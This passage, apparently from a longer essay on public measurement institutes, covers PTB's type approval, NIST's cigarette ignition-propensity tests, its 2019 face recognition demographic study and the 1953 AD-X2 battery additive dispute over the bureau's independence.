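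The World Trade Center towers collapsed on September 11, 2001, after aircraft struck them and started severe fires. According to *Center for Fire Research in the 70s*, the collapses raised concern that codes might not require enough testing of how beams and columns behave together, or of the connections between them, and that the furnace curve might not represent every possible fire. The well-established fire rating gave little indication of how a whole structure would fail.

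In 2002 Congress passed the National Construction Safety Team Act, which gave NIST a standing role in investigating serious building failures. Congress therefore needn't pass a new law after each collapse, but an investigation still starts only once a building has failed. The findings can affect later buildings only if somebody turns them into a test or a code requirement, and NIST can recommend such changes but can't impose them.

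### Approval before sale in Germany

PTB is the case hardest to reconcile with the view that measurement institutes take on protection work only after a disaster. According to PTB, its predecessor's first legal tasks date from 1898 and concerned electrical units and instruments. Since 2008 a single law, the Units and Time Act, has set out PTB's responsibilities for Germany's units. Its work in legal metrology and safety technology is the most relevant here.

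Much of the institute's legal metrology work involves type approval. The maker of a new measuring instrument submits a sample, and the institute tests whether it stays within the permitted error under the conditions in which it will be used. If it passes, the maker can sell instruments of the same design. Explosion protection uses a similar examination. Motors and switches can make sparks, so examiners check that equipment for places such as mines and refineries can't ignite any flammable gas in the air.

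These duties give manufacturers a reason to want the measurement. A manufacturer that can't sell a product without a certificate will request a test for every new model. The people at risk don't have to organise to get the test done, and it doesn't take a death to prompt it. Firms still make most of the requests, as the argument from demand predicts, but the law has led them to request safety tests too. The European AI Act will do something similar for some AI systems.

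Approval work is also less exposed to competition for grants. PTB raises about €24 million a year in outside funding for research projects, less than a tenth of its regular budget. These figures don't show how much PTB spends on safety, but an institute funded mainly from its regular budget can keep specialists and equipment between projects. That matters for explosion protection, where a laboratory may need the same skills for decades.

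The German case is limited evidence, however, because much of type approval concerns fair dealing rather than physical safety. Explosion protection is much better evidence, but buyers of equipment for a mine or refinery can also lose their own workers and buildings, so they have a strong interest in the test. Here too, commercial and safety demand largely coincide.

An approval duty also applies only to products the law covers, and the examiner needs a test before the first model arrives. The duty can keep a known hazard under measurement for a long time, but it does not cover a new hazard until somebody extends the law. Approving thousands of ordinary products could even leave less time to look for new hazards, which was Stratton's complaint about routine testing in 1908.

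PTB's work therefore shows that an order to protect the public needn't follow a recent disaster or expire when public attention moves on, but it doesn't show that an institute will protect the public without an order. Accidents may well have led to some of the original German rules, but a manufacturer that needs a certificate today has to get one regardless of when the last explosion happened.

The German institute may have done some safety testing without a legal duty to do so. Its staff tested thousands of boiler parts in 1899, but the first legal tasks that PTB lists were all electrical. Boiler regulations may instead have required the institute's customers, the makers or owners, to have the parts tested.

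### Whether an unelected laboratory should wait

Waiting for an order may be the right thing for a laboratory to do. Nobody elects its director, and a decision to study one product can hurt the firms that make it. Safety standards also involve choices that measurement can't settle. The 1967 fabrics law required standards to be reasonable and technologically practicable, as well as to protect people from unreasonable risk. Tribus gave the example of a flame-retardant treatment that raised the price of clothing by 25% and cut its life to a quarter. People would then pay five times as much to stay clothed:

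$$\frac{1.25}{0.25} = 5$$

Elected politicians, or officials who answer to them, should decide whether that is worth a certain number of prevented deaths. The same goes for taking a fabric off the market, which the law also allowed.

This is a good reason for an institute not to set limits or ban products on its own authority, but a much weaker reason not to develop a test. The U.S. Code (2021) lists methods for testing materials, structures and equipment among NIST's general functions, so Congress already permits it to work on many hazards without a separate law for each. Legislators also need some measurements before they can decide whether to act. Until NBS tried the 3-second flame, no member of Congress could have known that a nightgown might pass the usual test and still burn.

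A published test can hurt a product's sales even if no regulator adopts it, so the objection is still partly valid. But an institute can deal with it by asking the legislature for an order. It can do enough exploratory work to describe a hazard, report what a proper measure would cost and let the legislators decide. Stratton did roughly this when he asked Congress to pay for his survey of shop scales, and NBS did it again when it sought the fire research law of 1968; Congress could have refused either request.

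## Choosing the quantity: cigarette fires and face recognition

An institute can study a hazard for years, report its results honestly and still leave people unprotected because it measured the wrong quantity. In one small example, dangerous nightgown cotton could pass the flame test even though nobody had neglected clothing fires or altered a result.

A poor choice of measurand is harder to notice than neglect or tampering. If an institute does no work on a subject, that subject is missing from its list of programmes. When a result is changed or suppressed, somebody usually knows about it. But a poorly chosen measurand still comes with published figures, a method that other laboratories can repeat and a careful estimate of the error.

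One way to check whether the choice of measure matters much is to measure the same products both ways and compare the rankings. If the rankings disagree, the next question is who gains from the measure in use. But institutes also choose measures because they are cheap, repeatable or possible with the data at hand, so a poor choice doesn't prove that anybody favoured industry.

### Testing the mattress or the cigarette

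A dropped cigarette starts a fire only if it stays hot enough and lands on something that will smoulder. A government can therefore test furniture, at the expense of furniture makers, or cigarettes, at the expense of tobacco companies. The US federal government tested furniture. *Reduced Ignition Propensity Cigarettes* (Mehta, Fansler and colleagues, 2013), written by staff of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, explained that the commission could regulate mattresses and sofas but had no authority over cigarettes. Under its mattress standard, testers lay lit cigarettes on a mattress and pass or fail the mattress, not the cigarettes.

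Cigarette fires killed 1,492 people in the United States in 1987, according to the *Fire Safe Cigarette Act of 1990*. Alpert, Carpenter and colleagues (2005) traced attempts to regulate the cigarette itself back to 1979 in *The Effect of the New York State Cigarette Fire Safety Standard*. That year, after a cigarette fire in his district had killed five children and their parents, Massachusetts congressman Joseph Moakley introduced an unsuccessful bill to give the Consumer Product Safety Commission the power to regulate cigarettes.

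In the Cigarette Safety Act of 1984, Congress set up a study group to find out whether companies could make a cigarette less likely to ignite furniture, and what it would cost them. Richard Gann, a fire researcher at NBS, led the group. The Tobacco Institute, which lobbied for the cigarette companies, had four of the fifteen seats, and furniture makers had two. NIST's *Less Fire-Prone Cigarettes*, a list of the group's reports, includes studies of the effects on tobacco farming and jobs.

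For the tests, the cigarette industry made 32 kinds of experimental cigarette, covering every combination of two settings for five features: the type of tobacco, how densely it was packed, the thickness of the cigarette, the porosity of the paper and whether the paper contained a citrate additive. This let researchers separate the effect of each feature from the others. Thinner cigarettes with less tobacco and less porous paper were much less likely to start a fire. According to NIST, the group also found that some already patented design features reduced the risk. In 1987 the group concluded that a safer cigarette was technically feasible and might be commercially feasible.

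### The dispute over a test

Opponents of regulation could also draw an argument from the group's report. Its researchers had laid cigarettes on small imitation cushions, which worked well enough for comparing one cigarette with another. But fabrics and padding varied from batch to batch, and the group advised against using the method as a standard test. Ohlemiller, Villa and colleagues noted in *Test Methods for Quantifying the Propensity* (1993) that several state legislatures had delayed laws on cigarettes because there was no quantitative test. This is good evidence that a hazard without an accepted measure is harder to regulate.

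A legislature could have specified a cigarette design, such as a maximum thickness and packing density. Ohlemiller and colleagues thought this would misuse the results, since other features might also matter. They preferred a performance test, which would leave companies free to find their own solution.

According to Alpert and colleagues, tobacco companies argued for decades that safer cigarettes were technically impossible, would be more toxic and would not sell. The companies also denied that the proposed standards would reduce fires. *Fire-Safe Cigarette Issue* (1989), a confidential overview of the industry's position, concluded that the evidence did not point to a quick solution and that more research was needed.

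Some of the difficulty was real, because sofas come in many combinations of fabric and padding, and wear or cleaning can change how easily they smoulder. The NIST researchers agreed that nobody could test every cigarette on every sofa. That is a reason to agree on a few standard surfaces for testing, much as metallurgists agree on a standard way to dent steel, rather than to give up.

In the Fire Safe Cigarette Act of 1990, Congress ordered NIST to develop a standard test and try it on cigarettes already on sale. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had to collect data on fires, their costs and the toxicity of the smoke. Neither the 1984 Act nor the 1990 Act gave any agency the power to set a limit.

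### From cushions to filter paper

NIST had two tests ready by August 1993. In the cushion test, a technician laid a lit cigarette on a 20-centimetre square of cotton canvas over foam. The cushion counted as ignited if charring spread more than 10 millimetres from the cigarette. A full series took 144 cigarettes and about three days of staff time.

The other test replaced the cushion with layers of laboratory filter paper. The paper draws heat from the cigarette without smouldering, so a cigarette that keeps burning on it presumably has enough heat left to ignite a sofa. A series used 48 cigarettes and took about one day. In a NIST announcement that December, Gann recommended basing any standard on the cushion test. The cushion test distinguished better among cigarettes that ignited furniture easily, and it looked more like a real fire.

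Regulators ended up with the filter-paper test anyway, largely because of a supply problem. For the cushion test, NIST had chosen canvas that the military bought in large quantities, expecting it to be available indefinitely. *Robustness of Measuring the Ignition Strength of Cigarettes with ASTM Method E2187-02b* (Gann and Guthrie, 2003) reports that the standard fabrics were no longer in production when ASTM International, which publishes written standards, began work on the test in 1995. Legislators were drafting laws that needed a published method, so the ASTM committee turned to the filter-paper test and issued it as a standard in 2002.

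The test in that standard works as follows:

1. Keep the cigarettes for a day at about 23 °C and 55% relative humidity, and bring the filter paper to the same conditions.
2. Light a cigarette and let it burn, lying level, to a mark 15 millimetres along.
3. Lay it on the stack of filter paper in a chamber without draughts.
4. Record whether it burns all the way to the paper that covers the filter.
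5. Repeat this for 40 cigarettes and calculate the percentage that burned to the end.

New York State specified ten layers of paper and allowed at most 25% of the cigarettes, or 10 of 40, to burn to the end.

ASTM International's *ASTM E2187-20a*, a later version of the standard, describes the measurand as the probability that a cigarette on such a surface will generate enough heat to keep itself burning. Like Rockwell hardness, this quantity is defined by its procedure, so small details of the procedure can change the result. An early draft accidentally halved the thickness of a metal rim in the apparatus, from about 6 millimetres to 3. Another laboratory followed the draft and got different results, so NIST tested one kind of cigarette on 15 layers of normal paper, running 24 trials with each rim. It found that 71% of the cigarettes burned to the end with the original rim and 46% with the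 thinner one. The committee restored the original thickness.

A series of comparisons supported the paper test. In an earlier study, cigarettes ranked much the same on the cushions as on full-sized chairs made of the same materials. Gann and Guthrie then compared cushions with paper for a dozen kinds of cigarette, pairing each number of paper layers with one weight of canvas. The correlation was 0.98 for three layers, 0.93 for the ten layers that New York adopted, and only 0.55 for fifteen. An analysis of an industry study also found that about 80% of commercial upholstery fabrics gave cigarette rankings consistent with the cushion test.

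Ohlemiller and colleagues also left out draughts and the crevices between cushions. Industry studies had found that moving air substantially changed the ranking of some cigarettes. The researchers kept the air still because this was simplest, many fires probably start deep in a crevice where little air moves, and results from cushions and chairs had agreed despite differences in air flow. They avoided crevices because the result would depend on how the technician placed the cigarette. Both decisions were reasonable, but they made the test easier to repeat partly by making it less realistic.

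### New York's rule and the effect on deaths

New York passed its cigarette fire safety law in August 2000, and the rule took effect on 28 June 2004. In *To burn or not to burn* (2005), McGuire, who had campaigned for the rule for decades, called it the first product regulation of cigarettes anywhere.

Alpert and colleagues bought five popular brands in New York, Massachusetts and California and had a laboratory test them. On average, 10% of the New York cigarettes burned to the end, compared with 99.8% of those from the other two states. One New York brand scored 30%, above the limit, though repeat tests of the same cigarette can easily differ by that much. The manufacturers had added thin bands of less porous paper, which restrict oxygen when the burning tip reaches them. A convenience-store association had predicted that sales would fall by 40%, but the researchers found no decline.

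By 2011 every state had a similar law. *Association between fire-safe cigarette legislation and residential fire deaths* (Yau and Marshall, 2014) found that the death rate from home fires was 19% lower after these laws than before. In New York the rate fell from 8.00 to 6.75 per million people a year, or about 16%.

The 19% is probably too high as an estimate of what the laws achieved. Smoking materials caused about 23% of home fire deaths in 2010. If the share was similar before the laws, they would have had to prevent about four-fifths of those deaths:

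$$\frac{19}{23} \approx 0.83$$

By comparison, NIST reported a projection that nationwide use of the test would cut deaths from smoking-related fires by 30%, equal to about 7% of all home fire deaths. Yau and Marshall adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, race and state, but not for the year. Any decline already under way, for example because fewer people smoked or more homes had smoke alarms, would therefore look like an effect of the laws. They acknowledged that they could not show causation. *The Impact of Reduced Fire Risk Cigarettes Regulation on Residential Fire Incidents*, an Australian study, cites work by Bonander and colleagues that found no significant effect on fire deaths across the 50 states.

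Mehta and colleagues tested more directly whether results on filter paper predict results on furniture. They collected old and new versions of 13 kinds of cigarette, and the two versions behaved very differently on ten layers of paper. They then put 864 cigarettes of four kinds on mattresses, a futon and mattress pads. Smouldering started in 434 cases, and the new cigarettes were significantly less likely to cause it only when the analysis included one brand. The percentage of cigarettes that burned to the end on paper did not predict what happened on a mattress.

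In some of these trials the cigarette went out and the mattress kept smouldering. The paper test counts a cigarette that goes out as a success, even if it could still set fire to a sleeper's mattress. Manufacturers had also designed their bands to pass the paper test. Only one of the dozen cigarettes in Gann and Guthrie's comparison was identified as banded, so the close agreement between results on paper and on cushions may not hold for the cigarettes that companies now sell.

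The mattress results have limits too. The researchers chose surfaces partly because they tended to smoulder, so ordinary bedding might show a larger benefit. The commission also had not reviewed their conclusions. The laws probably prevented some deaths, but the evidence doesn't establish how many.

### What the tobacco industry delayed and what it supplied

Internal documents made public through a 1998 legal settlement show that tobacco companies had produced a less fire-prone cigarette years earlier but had not sold it. The companies were still publicly denying that such a cigarette was feasible. The documents also describe a decades-long political strategy to block legislation.

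One motive was fear of lawsuits. According to a 1983 British American Tobacco document quoted in *Time to legislate for fire-safe cigarettes in Australia*, the Tobacco Institute had decided not to work actively on self-extinguishing cigarettes "for product liability reasons". A company that sold one safer brand might have to explain to burn victims why its other brands were more dangerous. A standard test would make that comparison easy to present in court. McGuire counted 15 unsuccessful lawsuits before Philip Morris agreed in 2003 to pay $2 million to a young woman who had been badly burned as a toddler.

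The industry nevertheless did much to make the test workable. It made the experimental cigarettes, without which NIST would have struggled to vary one feature at a time. When one fabric gave different results after four years in storage, the tobacco company Lorillard measured the fabric's properties and found that they had not changed. Nine laboratories ran both tests in 1993 to see whether their results agreed. Gann and Guthrie counted five of these laboratories as being from the cigarette industry, although NIST (2001) had counted four.

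Companies could help with the measurement and still fight the limit. Between 1979 and 1993, the lack of a test gave legislators a reason to wait, but it can't explain the eleven years between the publication of NIST's tests and New York's rule. The industry's opposition and the lack of federal authority better explain that delay.

There is little sign that the tobacco companies' seats on the study group led to the choice of filter paper. NIST's researchers had recommended the more realistic test, but they lost access to the fabrics it used. The decision to test mattresses and leave cigarettes alone most clearly spared the tobacco industry, but it followed from the limits Congress had put on the commission's powers. An institute whose only duty was protection would have faced the same limits.

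### Two kinds of error in face recognition

NIST had more freedom to choose what to measure in its tests of face recognition software. This software converts each photograph of a face into a list of numbers, then compares two lists to score how similar the faces are. If the score reaches a threshold, $T$, the software treats the photographs as showing the same person.

It can make two kinds of error. A false match occurs when photographs of two different people score at or above the threshold, and a false non-match occurs when two photographs of the same person score below it. The rates are

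$$\text{false match rate} = \frac{\text{different-person pairs scoring } T \text{ or more}}{\text{all different-person pairs}}$$

$$\text{false non-match rate} = \frac{\text{same-person pairs scoring below } T}{\text{all same-person pairs}}$$

Raising the threshold reduces false matches and increases false non-matches, so either rate means little without the other.

Missed matches and false matches harm different people. Somebody whose phone fails to recognise them can usually try again, but a false match lets a stranger unlock the phone. When police or immigration officials search a database, a false match can lead to the false accusation, detention or deportation of someone who did not choose the software.

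NIST's work on face images goes back to the late 1990s, when the FBI asked it for guidance on taking mugshots. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) recalled in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* that this guidance explicitly addressed how to photograph both dark and light skin. In the later vendor tests, developers submitted their algorithms and NIST ran them on photographs that government agencies had collected. The results helped agencies choose software and gave developers a public ranking.

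Grother and colleagues wrote that developers in these tests had a "prime incentive" to reduce false negatives across the whole population. In one-to-one comparisons, a false negative is a false non-match. Developers who wanted a good ranking therefore had less reason to work on false matches within a small group. The overall score could be useful to both buyers and sellers and still leave out a risk to other people.

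### A tenfold difference behind a score of 99.9%

Suppose, with invented figures, that an algorithm compares a million pairs of photographs of different people. In 900,000 pairs both people belong to group A, and in 100,000 both belong to group B. The algorithm wrongly matches 1,000 pairs, so it is right 99.9% of the time. If $a$ is the false match rate for group A and the rate for group B is ten times as high, then

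$$0.9a + 0.1(10a) = 0.001, \qquad a \approx 0.00053$$

| Group | Pairs | False matches | False match rate | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900,000 | about 474 | 0.053% | 99.95% |
| B | 100,000 | about 526 | 0.53% | 99.47% |
| Both | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.10% | 99.90% |

Group B accounts for a tenth of the comparisons but more than half of the errors. Accuracy is still above 99% for both groups, so the difference is easy to miss.

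The overall score also gives the developer no particular reason to fix the problem. Cutting group B's error rate to the level of group A's would leave about 526 false matches and raise the score to 99.95%. Eliminating every error in group A and doing nothing for group B would leave about the same number of false matches and produce the same score, but every false match would fall on group B.

### The study of December 2019

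Grother and colleagues tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from mugshots, border crossings, and applications for visas and immigration benefits. False positive rates, which include false matches, often differed between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. False negative rates usually differed by less than a factor of 3.

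In the high-quality application photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common for people from Eastern Europe. Several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the faces used in training matter. In American mugshots, the false positive rate was highest for American Indians. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men, and rates were also higher for children and old people.

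Some developers' algorithms for searching a database showed no detectable difference in false positives between groups, so these differences were not inevitable. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reproduced NIST's summary, which noted that the most equitable of these algorithms were also among the most accurate. The overall score was therefore some guide to fairness, but a buyer couldn't rely on it. The same summary reported that searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots produced more false positives for African American women.

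The researchers also explained how a study of demographic differences can hide differences in false positives. Most systems apply one fixed threshold to everybody, but most academic studies compared groups at the same false positive rate, which in effect gives each group its own threshold. The comparison can then show only differences in false negatives.

The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade body, replied that error rates were low in absolute terms. Only four of 116 algorithms tested on mugshots had a false match rate above 1% for any demographic group. This is a fair point about a phone that few impostors will try to unlock, but it is less reassuring for a system that makes many comparisons. In a million comparisons of different people, a false match rate of one in a million gives about one false match, and a rate a hundred times higher gives about a hundred.

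### Why the group figures came late

NIST had reported on demographic differences before 2019. Grother and colleagues wrote that the broad effects of age and sex had been known since 2003, and that a 2011 study had noted that it mattered where a developer was based. From 2017 NIST reported about monthly on demographic effects in one-to-one comparisons, using smaller sets of photographs. The 2019 study added far more data and the first results for database searches.

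Outside research helped prompt NIST's study. A Georgetown University report had described the risks of biased face recognition in policing, and two MIT studies had found that software for guessing a person's sex performed poorly on black women. Grother and colleagues pointed out that the MIT researchers had not tested face recognition, but public discussion often treated the two tasks as the same. NIST undertook its study partly to find out whether face recognition software had similar problems.

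Overall scores also came first because measuring each group separately takes more data. Only the mugshots had labels for race, so the researchers used country of birth for the other photographs. Rare errors also take many comparisons to measure. If an algorithm makes no false matches in $N$ independent comparisons, a tester can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below $3/N$. Showing that a rate is below one in 100,000 therefore takes at least 300,000 comparisons for each group, and more when the same photographs appear in several pairs.

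NIST could use millions of government photographs, and few outside researchers had access to that many. Two of the earlier studies that Grother and colleagues reviewed involved fewer than 400 people each, and another involved about 13,000. NIST also received algorithms from 99 developers, many of whom presumably took part because a good result would help their sales. A separate safety body might have asked sooner whether false match rates differed between groups, but it could have had more trouble getting the software.

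Grother and colleagues planned to start reporting accuracy in a way that would push developers towards equal false positive rates, but fairness later disappeared from federal AI guidance. They also noted that nobody had formally set a tolerable difference between groups for any use of biometrics. An agency buying face recognition software could consult more than 1,200 pages of NIST's charts but had no equivalent of New York's 25% pass mark.

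## Independence: pressure on results and its effect on later work

A firm or a politician may dislike a result even when the institute has chosen a sensible quantity and measured it correctly. An institute has independence of results if nobody outside it can change or suppress its findings, or punish it for them. It has independence of agenda if it can study a subject and publish on it even when somebody powerful would rather it didn't.

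Losing the first can shrink the second, because directors remember what happened last time. Say a product test costs $5,000 and has a 1% chance of starting a dispute that costs the institute $2 million in staff time, lawyers and resignations. The expected cost in dollars is then

$$5{,}000 + 0.01 \times 2{,}000{,}000 = 25{,}000$$

or five times the price of the test. It doesn't help much if the institute turns out to be right, since it pays for the dispute anyway. A director who quietly drops such tests hasn't altered any result, and outsiders will rarely notice tests that nobody proposed.

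The best-documented case involves Battery AD-X2, a powder for reviving car batteries. In 1953 the Secretary of Commerce forced out NBS director Allen Astin after the bureau found that the powder did nothing. Astin got his job back within months, so the case is usually told as a victory for science. It is less clear what happened to the bureau's product testing.

### A small and awkward programme

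According to the National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953), product testing made up only about 1% of the bureau's work, and more than half of that was checking cement the government was buying. Tests for regulators cost less than $25,000 a year, about a twentieth of 1% of the total. They were mainly for the Federal Trade Commission, which dealt with misleading advertising, and the Post Office, which dealt with mail fraud.

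The bureau normally tested a commercial product only when another agency asked, and gave the results to that agency alone. It sometimes published general findings for consumers but left out brand names unless the makers agreed. NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of its official history, explains why any way of publishing could cause trouble. If the bureau named a product that failed, the maker could complain of unfair treatment, and if it praised one, the maker's rivals could complain. If it condemned a whole class of products without naming any, each maker could claim his was different.

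In 1942 Leandro Tomarkin, the promoter of a waterproofing paint called Aquella, asked the bureau to test it. The director, Lyman Briggs, agreed, apparently because the country needed cheap waterproofing for wartime buildings. Staff painted four walls, and that December they rated two "excellent" and two "good". They marked the report confidential but not preliminary. By June 1943, after about eight months of exposure, three walls were rated "good" and one "poor".

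A New York City board published the first report in full in 1944 and approved the paint, without mentioning the later results. Magazine articles praising Aquella followed. The bureau's next director, Edward Condon, wrote a letter correcting them, and more than 20,000 people who asked for information received copies. The governor of Georgia then complained on behalf of people who wanted to sell the paint, and in 1946 the Secretary of Commerce, Henry Wallace, retracted Condon's letter. The bureau sent out a summary of its results instead.

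A politician withdrew a director's statement about the measurements because it was bad for sales, although nobody had disputed the measurements themselves. This happened seven years before anybody tried to dismiss Astin.

### A powder with satisfied customers

Jess Ritchie, a businessman from Oakland, California, began selling a battery additive called AD-X2 in the late 1940s. It consisted almost entirely of sodium sulphate and magnesium sulphate (Glauber's salt and Epsom salt). The bureau had been testing battery additives since 1919 and had never found one that helped. In 1931 it issued a leaflet that dismissed them all without naming any.

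A lead-acid battery produces current by turning the material on its plates into fine crystals of lead sulphate, and charging reverses this. If the battery stands discharged for a long time, the crystals grow and harden, which makes the battery difficult to charge. Ritchie said his powder prevented or cured the problem. But slow charging can revive such a battery without any powder, and Ritchie's instructions told customers to charge slowly. A customer who followed them and whose battery recovered couldn't tell whether the powder had helped.

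Ritchie complained that the bureau had condemned his product, AD-X2, without trying it. A California senator took up his case in December 1948, and the next month the bureau's battery expert, George Vinal, included AD-X2 in tests he was already running. Vinal found no benefit and kept the results private.

The Federal Trade Commission asked for a test in March 1950, under pressure that came partly from industry. Ritchie's dealers were reviving old batteries and selling them cheaply, which worried the makers of new batteries, whose trade association had asked the commission to act. The dispute had firms on both sides, and the bureau's findings suited the established ones.

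That summer Condon let the National Better Business Bureau, a private group that campaigned against false advertising, publish a statement that named AD-X2, and the group distributed 50,000 copies. In its 1953 report, the National Bureau of Standards (NBS) blamed Ritchie's campaign for making the tests public. NIST concludes in its history that NBS followed its policy throughout, but also writes there that Condon's permission went against that policy. The permission gave Ritchie a reasonable complaint about procedure, even though NBS was right about the powder.

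In January 1951 the bureau published its evidence in Circular 504, using code letters for the products. Ritchie's sales fell from $75,000 in the first quarter of that year to $40,000 in the last. He had his distributors write to their senators, and 28 senators and one congressman contacted the bureau between July and December.

The Post Office requested a test in September 1951. Early in 1952 both agencies asked for more tests. Some of the earlier ones had used powder from the Better Business Bureau in Oakland, and a regulator bringing a case needed results for samples it had supplied itself. The new tests again showed no benefit.

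### The test of June 1952

Astin, who had succeeded Condon, hoped to settle the matter by using a procedure that Ritchie had proposed. The two sides negotiated changes, and the test took place in June 1952. It had four main features:

- Half of the batteries received AD-X2 and half did not, with the choice made at random.
- The batteries carried numbers, and only Astin knew which ones contained the powder.
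- Ritchie had an observer present throughout.
- At the end, a panel that included Ritchie's side inspected plates from five treated and five untreated batteries.

The bureau needed untreated batteries for comparison because slow charging alone could revive some batteries. If staff had put the powder in every battery, they would have seen the same improvement as Ritchie's satisfied customers and couldn't have told whether the powder caused it. The panel couldn't tell the treated plates from the untreated ones, and the electrical measurements showed no benefit from the powder.

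The two sides then argued about when to replace some of a battery's acid with water. Ritchie's procedure called for this whenever the density of the liquid rose above 1.280 times that of water. But the powder itself made the liquid slightly denser, so staff might have had to dilute only the treated batteries, and the two groups would then have differed in more than the powder. Astin believed that Ritchie had agreed to raise the limit to 1.325 and to dilute every battery on a charging line if enough of them exceeded it, but nobody had put this in writing. Ritchie called the change "a ruinous deviation" and listed nine others.

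A test like this can show only that any benefit was too small to detect under the conditions of the test, and a determined seller can always propose different ones. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran the next tests at the request of Blake O'Connor, who worked for the Senate's small business committee and supported Ritchie. In December 1952 the committee announced that the results favoured AD-X2. But MIT had used very dilute acid, of the kind found in a nearly flat battery, and had drawn no conclusion about the product's commercial value. NBS could reproduce only one of MIT's eight findings, which was that treated batteries gave off smaller bubbles while charging.

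The dispute was now taking far more of the bureau's time than its small testing budget would suggest. Between March 1952 and May 1953, eleven staff members tested AD-X2 on 126 batteries.

### What Weeks objected to

Sinclair Weeks, a businessman, became Secretary of Commerce in January 1953. The bureau had belonged to a commerce department since 1903, and a 1950 law had transferred its legal functions from the bureau's director to the secretary as part of a wider reorganisation. Weeks was a director of a company that had used AD-X2 and believed the product had saved an expensive battery.

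In late February the Post Office began returning Ritchie's mail marked "Fraudulent". Weeks asked the Postmaster General to lift the order, and the Postmaster General suspended it after three days. On 4 March Weeks's assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, stopped the bureau from giving the public any information on battery additives. On 24 March he told Astin that Weeks wanted his resignation.

Weeks explained himself to the Senate committee a week later. He said he was no scientist, but as a practical man he thought the bureau had not been objective enough, because its staff "discount entirely the play of the market place". His better argument was that the bureau was supposed neither to approve nor to condemn products, yet its findings could lead to a fraud order that a small firm had no means of fighting. A mistake by the bureau might therefore put the firm out of business.

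That is a good reason to let a firm see the evidence against it and appeal to somebody independent, but not to treat sales as evidence that a product works. Still, some of Ritchie's customers were experienced mechanics or managed fleets of vehicles, and they kept buying. Martin (2025), a historian of science, observes that it wasn't absurd for senators to ask why so few of these customers had noticed that the powder was useless. Astin would not speculate publicly, but his staff had a plausible answer. The packet told customers to clean the battery, top it up and charge it slowly, all of which can help.

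The senators wanted a test in ordinary use. The bureau considered this expensive and unnecessary, but later ran a small one. In July 1953 staff treated three of six batteries in the bureau's own power supply and put all six back into service. NIST reports that after ten and a half years the treated batteries had 3.5% of the electrical capacity of the others. Three batteries in each group are too few to show that the powder did harm, but the result is no evidence of a hidden benefit.

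### How Astin kept his job

Scientists who had never taken part in politics now did so. According to APS News' *In AD-X2 Controversy, Allen Astin and APS Defend Federal Science* (2024), the American Physical Society said in a statement that scientists had a duty not to shade their conclusions under political pressure. Newspapers that had sympathised with Ritchie changed sides. Nearly 400 of the bureau's staff threatened to leave.

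Weeks had two practical reasons to give way. About 85% of the bureau's work was defence research, and the head of its weapons programme warned that a loss of staff would set back the country's guided missile work. Weeks also wanted the National Academy of Sciences to review the battery tests, and its president refused unless Astin stayed for the time being. On 17 April, the day before the resignation was due to take effect, Weeks postponed it. In August he made Astin's return permanent. He also removed the bureau from the authority of Sheaffer, who resigned the next month.

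The bureau was able to resist largely because of its work unrelated to batteries. A small laboratory that tested only consumer products would have had the same evidence but far fewer ways to persuade a secretary to accept it.

The protest got Astin reinstated but didn't settle the dispute over AD-X2. The Post Office cancelled its fraud order in August 1953, citing conflicting scientific testimony. The Federal Trade Commission brought its own case in 1954. Its examiner decided that customers' testimony balanced the scientific evidence, and the commission dismissed the case in 1956. It didn't order Ritchie to stop making some of his claims until 1960, after he had started advertising that the government had tested and approved his product.

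### Two committees

Two committees examined the bureau in 1953, much as Astin had suggested to Weeks before being dismissed. The National Academy's committee, under the metallurgist Zay Jeffries, reviewed the work on batteries. It called the quality of the testing excellent and agreed that AD-X2 had no merit. It also recommended that the bureau stop testing the product.

The other committee, under Mervin Kelly, the president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, reviewed the bureau as a whole. Two of its ten recommendations, listed in NIST's *Divestiture and Reaffirmation, 1950-1957*, dealt with product testing. The committee recommended reducing repetitive tests, which it thought a poor use of the bureau's talents. It also recommended dividing responsibility for tests of commercial products, so that the secretary handled the political side and the director the technical side.

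This second proposal was meant to protect the bureau, and it probably made a director less exposed and the bureau's results more independent. But it also gave a politician more say over which products the bureau took on, which made its agenda somewhat less independent.

Kelly's committee was more concerned about money. Congress's funding for the bureau's own work had fallen from $8.7 million in 1950 to $7.4 million in 1953, while military contracts had grown enormously. The committee wanted more spending on basic measurement, and it wanted weapons work transferred to the military. About 2,000 staff moved in September 1953. The transfer was by far the largest change in the bureau's programme after the affair, and it had little to do with consumers.

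### Whether the bureau stopped testing named products

The bureau did largely withdraw from testing commercial products, but it took more than ten years and had other causes besides AD-X2.

| Activity | What happened |
|---|---|
| Distribution of Circular 504 | Stopped in spring 1953 and apparently never resumed |
| New circulars, handbooks and building reports | Needed the department's advance approval from April 1953 |
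| Tests of battery additives | Ended in 1957 |
| Expert testimony about additives | Continued until 1971 |
| Routine tests of goods for government buyers | Declined slowly and ended when the bureau moved to Gaithersburg, Maryland, in the mid-1960s |

The fate of Circular 504 is the clearest evidence of lasting damage. A department official first told the bureau to burn every copy, then settled for having them locked up. A photographer at the bureau copied the underlying data in case somebody destroyed it. The National Academy's committee vindicated the work that October, but the ban on distributing the circular seems to have stayed in place.

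The end of additive testing in 1957 also fits the pessimistic reading that such work had become too politically risky. But testing ended a year after the Federal Trade Commission dismissed its case, so regulators may simply have wanted fewer tests. They had less reason to order controlled tests after an examiner gave customers' stories equal weight. The bureau's agenda could therefore have shrunk even if its directors had been willing to continue.

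The decline in routine testing is weaker evidence. Most of this testing was of goods like cement, which had caused no scandal, and Kelly's committee sensibly wanted less of it because of the burden, which Stratton had also complained about in 1908. A later account by the National Bureau of Standards associates product testing with the bureau's early years and research on physical measurement with the period after the Second World War, so the change may have begun before AD-X2.

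The bureau had also never routinely exposed bad products by name. In 1948, before the dispute became serious, Vinal refused to test AD-X2, saying that the bureau didn't test commercial batteries or endorse products. The Aquella affair may have made the bureau's staff more careful, but the policy existed before it.

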